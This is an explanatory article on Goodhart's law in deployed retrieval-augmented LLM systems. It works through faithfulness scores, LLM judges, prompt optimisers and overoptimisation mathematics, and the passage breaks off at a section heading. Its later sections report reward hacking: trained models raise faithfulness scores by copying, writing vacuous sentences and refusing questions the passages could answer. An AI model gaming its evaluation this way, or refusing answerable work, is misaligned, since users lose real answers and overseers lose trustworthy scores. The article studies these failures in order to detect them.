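# Goodhart's law in the feedback loops of deployed LLM systems: what happens when evaluation scores tune retrieval, prompts and knowledge bases

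## How production scores become changes to the system

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people chose it to measure once they use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England and observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down when the authorities use it to control the economy. The wording most people now quote, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

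The same problem can arise in companies that answer questions with large language models. Many use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to the model along with the question. The team that runs such a system often scores a share of its live answers and uses the scores to decide what to change. The score is then a proxy, a number that the team optimises in place of the quality it wants. The arrangement is a closed loop when the scores of past answers are used to change the system that produces later ones.

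### From a question to an answer

A hypothetical online electronics retailer runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant resembles the one in Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026), which describes how the business-review company built a chatbot on about 370 help articles. A customer asks, "Can I send these headphones back, and when would I get my money?"

Before a customer asks anything, an embedding model converts each piece of help text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the team stores these lists in an index. The team also has to decide how large the pieces should be. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cut 40,181 medical passages into 45,491 chunks of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with an overlap of 50 tokens so that a sentence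 on a boundary would not get lost. Yelp's engineers kept their articles whole and indexed mainly the titles, summaries and headings, because a short query such as "reset password" matched poorly against a 500-word article that mentions it once.

When a question arrives, the retriever embeds it too and fetches the nearest entries in the index. Yelp's version returns at most five articles and drops any below a similarity threshold. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together to judge their match more closely. Bal and Puhan's reranker took 30 candidates and kept 10. The share of relevant passages rose from 0.809 to 0.852, while coverage of the evidence needed for the answer fell from 0.887 to 0.852. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, but changing a retrieval setting often improves one measure and worsens another.

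The prompt combines fixed instructions, the retrieved passages and the customer's question. Bal and Puhan instructed their model to answer only from the documents, cite them, and say when the evidence was insufficient. The language model then writes the answer. Yelp runs a few final checks before the customer sees it. One of them checks links, because the model often generated fake ones.

### Computing a faithfulness score

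The retailer now wants to know whether the assistant sticks to its help pages. A faithfulness score measures this as the share of an answer's claims that a checker finds supported by the retrieved passages. The usual calculation comes from *Ragas* (2023) by Es, James and colleagues, and uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or label another system's output. The judge splits the answer into short factual statements, then labels each one yes or no depending on whether the passages support it. The score is F = |V| / |S|, where S is the set of statements and V is the subset labeled yes.

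Suppose the retriever fetched one help page on refunds, and the assistant wrote: "You can return the headphones within 30 days of delivery. We refund your original payment method within 5 business days, and return shipping is free." The refund page covers everything except the cost of shipping. (The refund terms come from a sample document in Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from a company that makes monitoring software.)

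| Claim in the answer | Supported by the page? | Free of contradiction with the page? |
|---|---|---|
| Returns are possible within 30 days of delivery | Yes | Yes |
| The refund goes to the original payment method | Yes | Yes |
| The refund takes up to 5 business days | Yes | Yes |
| Return shipping is free | No | Yes |
| Score | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

The last column follows a second, also widely used definition. According to DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, the manual page for a popular open-source testing library, a claim counts as truthful if it does not contradict anything in the retrieved passages. An option to stop counting ambiguous claims as faithful is off by default. But the manual is inconsistent, because its FAQ describes the stricter rule, under which a true statement that is missing from the passages counts as unfaithful. A team could easily believe it was measuring whether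 the passages support a claim when it was only measuring whether they contradict it.

Bal and Puhan ran DeepEval's faithfulness metric on 250 medical questions under five retrieval strategies, and then on the same questions with no retrieved passages. Faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval and rose to 0.978 without it because, they explain, an answer can't contradict an empty context. Their measure of whether the answer addressed the question fell from at least 0.658 with retrieval to 0.287 without it.

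Neither definition measures whether the passages are true. If the retailer cut its return window to 14 days last week and nobody updated the help page, "30 days" still passes under both. If a separate page, which the retriever missed, sets a fee for return shipping, the second definition gives a perfect score to an answer that will cost the customer money. If the retriever had found that page and the answer had stayed the same, the score would have dropped to 0.75.

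Es and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators, using questions about 50 recent Wikipedia pages. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one answer from the page and one without it, and the annotators picked the more faithful one. The Ragas score agreed with them in 95 percent of the comparisons, against 72 percent when ChatGPT simply rated each answer from 0 to 10. This is good evidence for splitting answers into claims, but weaker evidence that a live score of 0.75 is accurate, because the two answers in each pair were produced so differently. A support team mostly compares answers that were all written with retrieved passages, where the differences are smaller. Langfuse advises teams to have a person label 20 to 50 of their own answers and compare the labels with the judge's.

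Scoring every answer is expensive, and Langfuse suggests that scoring 5 to 10 percent of traffic is usually enough to see a trend. These scores arrive after the customer has read the answer, so stopping a bad answer beforehand requires a guardrail, a separate check in the live path.

### Risk signals

Risk signals are any signs in production, other than faithfulness scores, that an answer may be bad. Some come from software and others from customer behavior, and each can also appear when the answer was fine. datascale-ai's *Online Feedback Loops and Knowledge Updates*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes most of the signals below and stresses that feedback needs review before anyone treats it as a label.

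| Risk signal | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| A guardrail or safety filter flags the answer | A correct paraphrase differs too much from the source wording |
| A hallucination detector gives a high score | The detector misread a correct inference |
| The customer clicks thumbs-down | The answer was right but long, or the refusal was proper |
| The customer writes a correction | The customer is mistaken |
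| The customer rewords the question or asks again | The customer wants more detail |
| The conversation goes to a human agent | Company policy requires a person for this subject |
| A complaint or support ticket follows | The complaint concerns the policy, not the answer |
| The customer leaves without a word | The answer solved the problem |

The software signals also miss some kinds of error. Dwivedi and Mishra (2025), in *AutoRAG-LoRA*, trained a hallucination detector on data that was roughly 70 percent synthetic. They made the synthetic examples by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting negations in sound answers. A detector trained this way may catch wrong numbers more reliably than omitted conditions, such as a return policy's exclusion of opened goods.

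### What a score can change

A low score does not identify the faulty part. The datascale-ai chapter proposes a short chain of questions for each failure. Does the right content exist in the knowledge base? Did the retriever fetch it? Did it reach the prompt? If all three hold and the answer is still wrong, the fault lies in generation. The answers point to the three things that a team can change without retraining the model: the prompt, the retrieval settings and the documents. (Dwivedi and Mishra's detector triggers a fourth kind of change, since it adjusts small add-on weights in the model itself.)

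```
question
   |
   v
retriever and reranker  <--- retrieval settings <---+
   |         ^                                      |
   |         +--- index <--- help pages <-----------+
   v                                                |
language model  <----------- prompt <---------------+
   |                                                |
   v                                                |
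answer                                              |
   |                                                |
   v                                                |
faithfulness score and risk signals                 |
   |                                                |
   v                                                |
a person or an automatic optimiser -----------------+
```

Either a person or a program can carry out the step on the bottom line of the diagram. In the manual version, somebody looks at a dashboard, reads failed answers, guesses at the cause, makes a change and measures again. *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, an essay for practitioners, describes this as the scientific method applied to a product, and warns that teams with automated judges still have to label answers by hand. In the automatic version, a program proposes changes and keeps the ones that score best.

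The food-delivery company DoorDash has published unusually full accounts of a manual feedback loop around its support chatbot, which answers delivery workers and customers. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail, an LLM judge and a team of human reviewers, whose findings lead to edits of the help articles, changes to retrieval and new prompts. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, faster process for revising prompts. When reviewers spot a recurring fault, the team writes a yes/no test for an LLM judge and adjusts the test until the judge's results agree well enough with human labels. A second language model then plays the customer in simulated chats, more than 200 of them in under five minutes. Engineers revise the prompt, or the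 information that goes into it, and repeat the simulation until the pass rate reaches a preset level. They then run a controlled comparison on live traffic. Warne and colleagues report that this process cut hallucinations by 90 percent in simulation and that the improvement carried over to production.

Software vendors sell the automatic version of this step. A prompt optimiser is a program, usually containing a language model, that proposes new prompts and keeps those that score best. Datadog's *Prompt Optimization* describes a cycle in which the product runs an application on a dataset, measures the results, and has a reasoning model rewrite the prompt, repeating until the metrics reach their targets or it hits the limit on rounds. Databricks' *MLflow Prompt Optimization (beta)* offers something similar, and OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* is a tutorial that runs from quick manual edits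 to a fully automated loop. Some tools are only partly automated. For example, Easton (2026), in *Your traces already know how to fix your prompt*, presents one that reads production logs and proposes a single edit for a person to accept. These manuals and tutorials show that automatic loops are easy to obtain, but not how many companies leave one running.

The clearest description of how scores change retrieval settings comes from *RAGXplain* (Cohen, Houri and colleagues, 2026), a research system from the website builder Wix. An LLM judge scored up to six aspects of each answer, then a reasoning model looked for patterns in the failures and recommended changes to settings such as the number of passages fetched or the overlap between chunks. People applied the recommendations once, and results improved on several metrics across five question-answering benchmarks. One guided pass on a fixed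 benchmark is a much less demanding test than a loop that runs every week on live traffic.

Scores also lead to changes in the knowledge base. *A scalable LLM approach to enhancing chatbot knowledge with user-generated content* (Luo, Jia and Xie, 2025) describes how DoorDash collects the chats that its bot handed over to human agents and groups them by topic. A language model uses the agents' replies to draft a new help article for each informational topic, and specialists review the draft. In the busiest topics, 78 percent of conversations in the control group went to a human agent, compared with 43 percent in the group whose bot had the new articles. But DoorDash used handovers both to select the articles and to measure their success, and the paper does not separately report how many of the avoided handovers ended in a correct answer.

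Research prototypes go further and remove the reviewer. *EvoRAG* (2026) stores knowledge as a network of small facts. An LLM judge scores each whole answer from 1 to 5, and the system uses that score to calculate how much influence each fact behind the answer gains or loses over later answers. Other designs store customers' comments for retrieval, which *RAGOps* (2025) treats as a normal part of operating such a system. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026) reports a trial with 210 comments that users of a company's internal assistant had left with a dislike. For 80 reworded test questions, the system retrieved the relevant comment 95 percent of the time. An LLM judge found that it used the comment in only 61 percent of its answers, and neither figure establishes that the comments were correct.

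Ordinary benchmarks don't capture these changes. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that such benchmarks hold the model and the documents fixed, while teams routinely correct deployed systems after mistakes.

### A wrong number and a wrong direction

The consequences of an LLM judge's errors depend on how the score is used. Suppose the retailer only displays the score on a dashboard, an arrangement called an open loop. The judge wrongly passes 5 claims in every 100, so the dashboard shows 0.95 where careful human readers would have found 0.90. The team may be overconfident as a result, but the error doesn't change the answers customers get.

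In a closed loop, the same judge helps to choose the next version of the assistant. Its errors do damage mainly when they favour some versions over others, since the best version would still come out on top if an error affected them all equally. Bal and Puhan's experiment did not study feedback loops, but it shows how such an error could mislead a team. A team that picked among their six set-ups by faithfulness alone would have picked the one with no retrieval, and its dashboard would have shown progress. Every later improvement would then have started from an assistant that no longer consulted the documents.

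No competent team would switch retrieval off by accident, and in that experiment the relevance score would have exposed the mistake at once. Smaller errors of the same type are harder to notice. For example, a prompt that encourages the retailer's assistant to add friendly details that the help pages don't mention can raise a score that only penalises contradictions. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the team or the optimiser only has to keep whatever scores higher. The more versions it tries, the more likely it is to find one that the judge overrates.

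Closed loops often lead to real improvements when the score tracks quality reasonably well, and DoorDash's results are hard to explain otherwise. But it is hard to distinguish real improvements from gains in the score alone using only the loop's own evaluations. Warne and colleagues calibrate their judge against people before they rely on it, which helps. After release, however, they monitor live traffic with the same evaluations that guided the prompt changes, so a fault that went undetected during development would probably go undetected in production too.

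## Why optimising an imperfect score inflates it

To work out how far the judge overrates the winning version, let J be the true quality of a version of the assistant, averaged over customers' questions, and let Ĵ be the average score the judge gives it. The gap between them is g = Ĵ − J. If careful human readers would find 80 percent of the version's claims supported and the judge reports 85 percent, then J is 0.80, Ĵ is 0.85 and g is 0.05.

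Since Ĵ = J + g, a high score can come from high quality, a large gap or both, so a loop that keeps the highest-scoring versions favours larger gaps as well as higher quality. Wahi (2026) describes the problem this way in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* and suggests reporting how much g has changed from the starting version. The change in g distinguishes a judge that was always too generous from one whose errors the optimisation has begun to exploit.

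Nobody can observe J directly, so teams approximate it with human labels, which contain mistakes too. The retailer also wants more than faithfulness, since an answer can be faithful and useless. The calculations below ignore the retailer's other goals and use J to mean only faithfulness as careful readers would judge it.

### The four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal, and say that several often occur together.

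The regressional variant comes from noise. In their simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for an error that raises it. If the retailer tests two equally good prompts on different samples of questions, the prompt tested on the easier questions wins, and its score overstates its quality.

In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the goal well over the ordinary range, but optimisation pushes the system outside that range. Among the prompts the retailer's team would normally write, those that keep answers close to the help pages may well be better on every count. But a prompt that makes the assistant paste in an entire help page would score close to 1, and the customer would still have to search it for the return window.

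Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on the proxy without improving the goal. Customers who can't get an answer ask for a human agent, so handovers are a reasonable sign of failure. If the retailer hides the button for reaching an agent, handovers fall, but the customers still have no answer.

The adversarial variant requires another party with its own aims. Suppose the retailer hires an agency to write prompts and pays it according to the faithfulness score. The agency could find out which judge the retailer uses and tailor its prompts to that judge. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for failures created by such incentives, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where officials offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

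When noise or unusual cases affect a score, selection alone can inflate it. The inflation is easy to calculate in simple settings.

### Picking the best of 20 noisy scores

Suppose the optimiser proposes 20 prompts for the retailer's assistant. Their true faithfulness is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Each measurement adds an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation.

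Variances add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.0283. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt should therefore score about 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.0283 = 0.853.

A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the true quality to expect behind such a score:

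expected J = mean + (Ĵ − mean) × Var(J) / (Var(J) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so the fraction is one half. The winner's true score is therefore about 0.80 + 0.053 / 2 = 0.826, and the other half of the apparent gain is noise. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated the item's value.

The retailer still comes out ahead, since 0.826 is better than 0.80. Manheim and Garrabrant note that only an exact measure avoids this effect. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, says it is apparently the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives how much to discount the score. The team would apply the formula above before announcing an improvement. To do so, it needs an estimate of the measurement error, which it can get by scoring one prompt on several fresh samples of questions.

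How much of the gain is noise depends on the size of the test and how much the candidates really differ. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, a test of about 156 questions has a standard error of 0.02. Four times as many questions would halve that error. The winner's score on the dashboard would then be lower than with the smaller test, at about 0.842, but its true quality would be higher, at 0.833.

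By contrast, a loop that has run for months has already found the large improvements, so the remaining candidates are nearly equal. If their true faithfulness varies by only 0.005 and the measurement error is still 0.02, the best of 20 will score about 0.84 but have a true faithfulness of 0.802. About 94 percent of the apparent gain is noise, and a team that repeats this selection every week can report steady progress while true faithfulness hardly changes.

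### When a few prompts exploit the judge

Adding test questions reduces random error but not systematic error, because the judge makes the same mistake each time. For example, a judge that penalises only contradictions will pass friendly but unsupported details no matter how many questions the test contains.

Suppose 1 percent of the prompts the optimiser might propose exploit such a weakness. The chance that a search of n prompts includes at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 18 percent for 20 prompts and 87 percent for 200.

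To see the effect on quality, suppose also that an exploiting prompt has a true faithfulness of 0.78 but scores 0.90, and wins whenever it appears. The other prompts behave as in the previous calculation.

| Prompts tried | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's average score (Ĵ) | Winner's average true faithfulness (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.801 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.836 | 0.815 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.861 | 0.818 |
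| 50 | 39% | 0.878 | 0.811 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.897 | 0.788 |

The score rises with each row of the table. True faithfulness peaks between 10 and 20 prompts and then falls, and after 200 prompts the retailer would have done better to pick one at random. The exact figures depend on invented inputs, but the pattern only requires exploits that are rare, score well and are worse than the alternatives.

Fresh test questions would not reveal the problem, because the exploiting prompt would score about 0.90 on those too. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a similar point with a deliberately simple example of choosing a treatment from historical data. In the example, the predictive model is accurate on past cases, past treatments were random, and the analyst uses separate samples for choosing and checking. The predicted benefit of the chosen treatment can still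 be entirely illusory, because the optimiser picks a treatment with hardly any data.

The size of rare errors matters more than their frequency. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of extreme optimisation depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how likely very large errors are. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long tails make Goodhart effects more likely. The retailer's judge gives faithfulness scores that can't exceed 1, so its errors have no infinite tail and the result applies only by analogy.

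It does suggest that a judge's average agreement with people is a poor guide to how it will behave in a feedback loop. A judge that is right about 99 prompts in 100 looks excellent in a calibration test, but the optimiser may then select the one prompt that the judge gets wrong.

### Overoptimisation curves

The rise and fall in the last column of the table is called an overoptimisation curve. The standard reference is the 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues, who studied language models in training. The judge in that setting is a reward model, trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer.

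Using human labels to track quality throughout optimisation would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons that the gold model had labeled. They optimised against these proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

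For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain, so quality peaks at d = α / 2β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it for values up to 60,000. β was smaller for larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons produced better gold scores.

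They also explain why noise alone can't produce the decline. Under the formula for noisy scores, a higher score always implies higher expected quality, even if the gain is smaller than it looks. They attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal variant, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Similarly, the last column of the table above would never fall without the exploiting prompts.

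*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a later survey, describes this pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a sharp example from a model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. On a set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong after training that it had got right before, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

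But true quality does not always decline. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, the true quality of best-of-n answers has at most one turning point as n grows. That leaves four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Their abstract calls the rise and fall "inevitable", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. In one experiment, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only among its highest-scoring responses. This was enough to make true quality collapse at large n.

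Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. If M is the number of labeled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, K or log M. Once K is larger than log M, only more labels can increase the gain, and they do so slowly, since √(log M) grows by about 40 percent when M rises from 600 to 300,000. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fit this law closely, although for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fit almost as well.

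Apart from the legal study, this evidence comes mostly from experiments that treated another model's scores as the truth. None of these papers traces a full curve for a live RAG system. The closest case that Wahi cites is a single before-and-after comparison of a production prompt that raised its pass rate by imitating the judge's vocabulary. The mechanism should apply to the retailer's loop, because it depends only on selection and a flawed score. But the coefficients won't carry over, so a team can't use any published number to work out how many prompts it can safely try.

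### Weights, selection and prompts

Most of the measured evidence concerns changes to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or selection among finished answers. Teams that run RAG systems more often change prompts. Wahi compares all three approaches in a framework paper that combines mathematics, published cases and a small numerical illustration. The paper reports no new experiments with language models.

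Selection is the easiest to analyse. Best-of-n returns one of n answers the model produced, so it can raise the probability of any particular answer by at most a factor of n. If the retailer's assistant gives a particular misleading answer once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-20 can return it at most 20 times in 1,000. The KL divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n, using natural logarithms.

The limit comes from ranking answers by score on a scale u from 0 to 1. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, and the best of n answers has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over these best answers. Their average log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 2.05 for n = 20 and 4.30 for n = 200.

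This expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers had treated it as exact. The bound is close when every answer is improbable, as with long free text, but can be far off when there are few possible answers. For example, if a model chooses between two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes.

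Prompt changes have no comparable limit. The model reads the prompt with every question, so a single line can alter every answer, while a page of new instructions may change almost nothing. If somebody adds "Mention fees only when the customer asks about them" to the retailer's prompt, thousands of answers about returns will omit the shipping charge. A cap on the number of edits makes a change easier to review but, as Wahi points out, doesn't cap the change in behaviour. When the best of 20 prompts is chosen, the best-of-n limit applies only to how far the winner can differ from the optimiser's typical proposals, and those may already be far from the prompt in use.

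The distance a system has moved does not necessarily show how badly its score has been inflated, and Wahi gives a counterexample. Suppose an assistant can give three replies, each with probability 1/3. All three are worthless, but the judge gives the second full marks, so the gap g starts at 0.333.

| Change | Probabilities of the three replies | KL divergence from the start | Gap g |
|---|---|---|---|
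| None | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Large | 0.700, 0.150, 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Small | 0.333, 0.400, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

The large change moves the assistant away from the reply that the judge overrates, while the small one moves it towards that reply. Distance still limits how much the gap g can change. If the judge's errors span a range of width W, g can change by at most W√(KL/2), which in this example is 0.37 for the large change and 0.08 for the small one. This limit doesn't show which way the gap will move. Distance is also a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to reduce it.

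Wahi's numerical illustration applies simple formulas for the three methods to a system with five possible answers and a starting quality of 0.31. When the judge overrated answers that were rare at first, quality ended at 0.60 with the formula for prompts, 0.40 with the one for weights and about 0.10 with the one for selection. When the judge instead overrated an answer that was already common, quality ended at 0.04 with the formula for prompts. The formulas are too artificial to predict how real systems would behave, but they refute the idea that one method is always safer than another.

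### Errors that do no harm

If the judge overrates every version by the same amount c, then Ĵ = J + c, and the ranking by score still matches the ranking by quality. The same is true if the judge compresses or stretches the scale without changing the order.

Testing every candidate on the same questions makes some harmful errors harmless, because an unusually easy set of questions then raises all the scores together. In the 20-prompt calculation, this would cancel part of the noise and leave only the errors that differ from prompt to prompt.

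It is hard to know whether an error is constant. The retailer might compare the judge's scores with those of human readers on its last ten prompts and find them 0.05 too high each time. This would be good evidence about similar prompts, but an optimiser may propose a very different prompt next. Even a constant error matters when the team compares the score with a fixed pass mark. If the judge scores 0.05 too high, an assistant worth 0.85 would pass a release rule that requires 0.90.

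## How answers change when the faithfulness score is the target

Even a perfectly accurate judge can favour bad answers, because a faithfulness score doesn't measure how much an answer tells the customer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a report on self-improving agents, argues that an optimiser tends to satisfy a learnable signal instead of the true goal when the signal is cheaper to satisfy. A faithfulness score has at least four cheap routes to a high value. The retailer's customer, who asked whether the headphones can go back and when the money would arrive, might receive any of these:

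| Shortcut | What the assistant writes | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The whole refund page, word for word | Has to find the two relevant lines |
| Writing less | "You can return them within 30 days." | Doesn't learn when the money arrives |
| Writing sentences that need no evidence | "You would like to return your headphones." | Learns nothing |
| Declining | "I can't find that in our help pages." | Has to look elsewhere, although the page has the answer |

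The first three would normally score 1.00, and many checkers also pass the fourth. The assistant's original answer scored 0.75 because it wrongly promised free return shipping, but it answered both questions.

Leaving out a false sentence helps the customer, but a model often can't identify which of its sentences are false. It can therefore raise its average score by dropping every risky sentence, including true and useful ones. Declining to answer is also right when the help pages lack the answer, though scoring it fairly is a separate problem.

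### Why copying raises the score

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, give the fullest account of these shortcuts in RAG. They score whole sentences instead of separate claims, so their score R is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported. The checker, a small model, estimates the probability that the passages support a sentence and passes it at 0.5 or above. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words lie in word-for-word matches of five or more words with the passages. Every other sentence counts as written.

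Suppose an answer has n sentences, including n_c copied ones. Let s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the checker passes, and s_a the share of the written ones. The checker then passes n_c·s_c + (n − n_c)·s_a sentences in total. Dividing by n, and using ρ for the share of copied sentences n_c/n, gives

R = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences pass more often than written ones, R rises with every sentence the model copies instead of writing. Pham and colleagues estimated the difference from RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. Among 131,087 sentences, 12.2 percent of the written ones contained an error, compared with 1.9 percent of the copied ones. So s_a is 0.878 for written sentences and s_c is 0.981 for copied ones, a difference of 0.103.

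| Share of copied sentences (ρ) | Calculation | Score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.878 + 0.2 × 0.103 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.878 + 0.8 × 0.103 | 0.96 |

The score rises by 0.06 although the sentences the model writes in its own words are no more reliable. The calculation assumes that both support rates stay the same as copying increases, which may not be true in a real system.

These labels came from people, so a better judge would not remove the effect. Copying raises both true faithfulness J and the judge's score Ĵ, and the gap between them can stay at zero. The answers get worse on qualities that J does not measure, such as whether they fit the question.

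The effect also appears without exact copying. Pham and colleagues sorted written sentences by how closely each resembled its nearest sentence in the passages. The checker passed 74.8 percent of the least similar third and 91.4 percent of the most similar third. A system could therefore raise its score by lightly paraphrasing the passages, in ways a plagiarism test would not catch.

Researchers on text summarisation encountered this problem earlier. According to Pham and colleagues, Ladhak and colleagues found in 2022 that gains in faithfulness often come from copying the source, and Roit and colleagues found in 2023 that rewarding consistency with the source can make summaries less informative. Pham and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang, in which more precise citations were associated with more copying and with answers that people found less useful.

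Readers sometimes need copied text. A customer disputing a warranty claim may want the exact wording, and Pham and colleagues accept that a plain faithfulness score suits such uses. But a copied sentence repeats any mistakes in its source, and the help page it comes from wasn't written to answer this customer's question.

### Training a model on the score

To see what happens under strong optimisation, Pham and colleagues trained four open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The 3,689 training questions came from RAGTruth and from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. The researchers prompted the models to use only the passages, to answer in their own words and to say so if the passages didn't contain the answer. The training score came from the checker Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. For evaluation, the researchers added two other checkers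 and an LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, none of which was used in training.

The researchers trained the model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to each question, eight in this case, and makes the model more likely to produce those that scored above the group's average. They also tried DPO, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the higher-scoring one.

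The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. A sentence is vacuous if the checker would pass it with only the question as evidence. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The table gives vacuous sentences as a percentage of the written sentences that passed. Exact match is the percentage of the expected short answers that appear in the response.

| Measure | No training | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with copy penalty | DPO |
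|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (R × 100) | 87.1 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 94.6 |
| Exact match (%) | 45.5 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 20.2 | 41.8 |
| Copied words (%) | 38.8 | 72.8 | 39.2 | 11.8 | 53.4 |
| Length (words) | 73.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 36.9 | 55.7 |
| Vacuous sentences (%) | 21.5 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 67.4 | 16.9 |
| Refusals (%) | 6.1 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 64.5 | 1.7 |

Plain GRPO brought the score close to its maximum. By the end, 81 percent of the model's answers contained no written sentence, even though the prompt still included the instruction to answer in its own words. Readers also got about two-fifths fewer of the expected facts.

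Llama-3.1-8B's most frequent sentences instead became "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its faithfulness score reached 99.8, while exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5. Copying also fell, from 45.5 to 4.6 percent, so a team that checked only for copying would have thought the model had improved.

The usual defense is a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty kept copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and less informative, and the refusal rate more than doubled.

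Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty would not have solved this. The best solution under the penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's score and β is the penalty's strength. Suppose a model is equally likely to give an empty answer that scores 1.00 and a useful one that scores 0.75. With β at 0.04, the best solution makes the empty answer about 500 times as likely as the useful one. With a penalty ten times stronger, the empty answer is still 1.9 times as likely. The argument is theoretical, because real training stops well short of this solution and the researchers tested only β = 0.04. It does show that a stronger penalty weakens the shortcut only by weakening the whole effect of training.

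The copy penalty targeted copying more directly. It subtracted a small amount from the score for copied text, so that a copied sentence should earn no more than one the model wrote itself. Copying fell sharply, but the model then declined 64.5 percent of the questions, and its average score was still 92.0. The checker must have passed most of these refusals, because the average could not have exceeded 35.5 if it had failed them all.

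Many of these refusals were wrong. Across all four models and five test sets, 47.2 percent of the refusals after training with a copy penalty were on questions that the passages at least partly answered, according to the LLM judge. The original models refused much less often, and 85.4 percent of their refusals were on questions whose answer was not in the passages.

*Better Call Reward* reports what it calls strategic abstention in a legal model. While the training score kept rising, accuracy on yes/no questions eventually fell from 0.500, about the level of random guessing, to 0.072. The training score counted surface features such as citations and legal terms, so the result provides little evidence about faithfulness scores in particular.

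### Giving credit sentence by sentence

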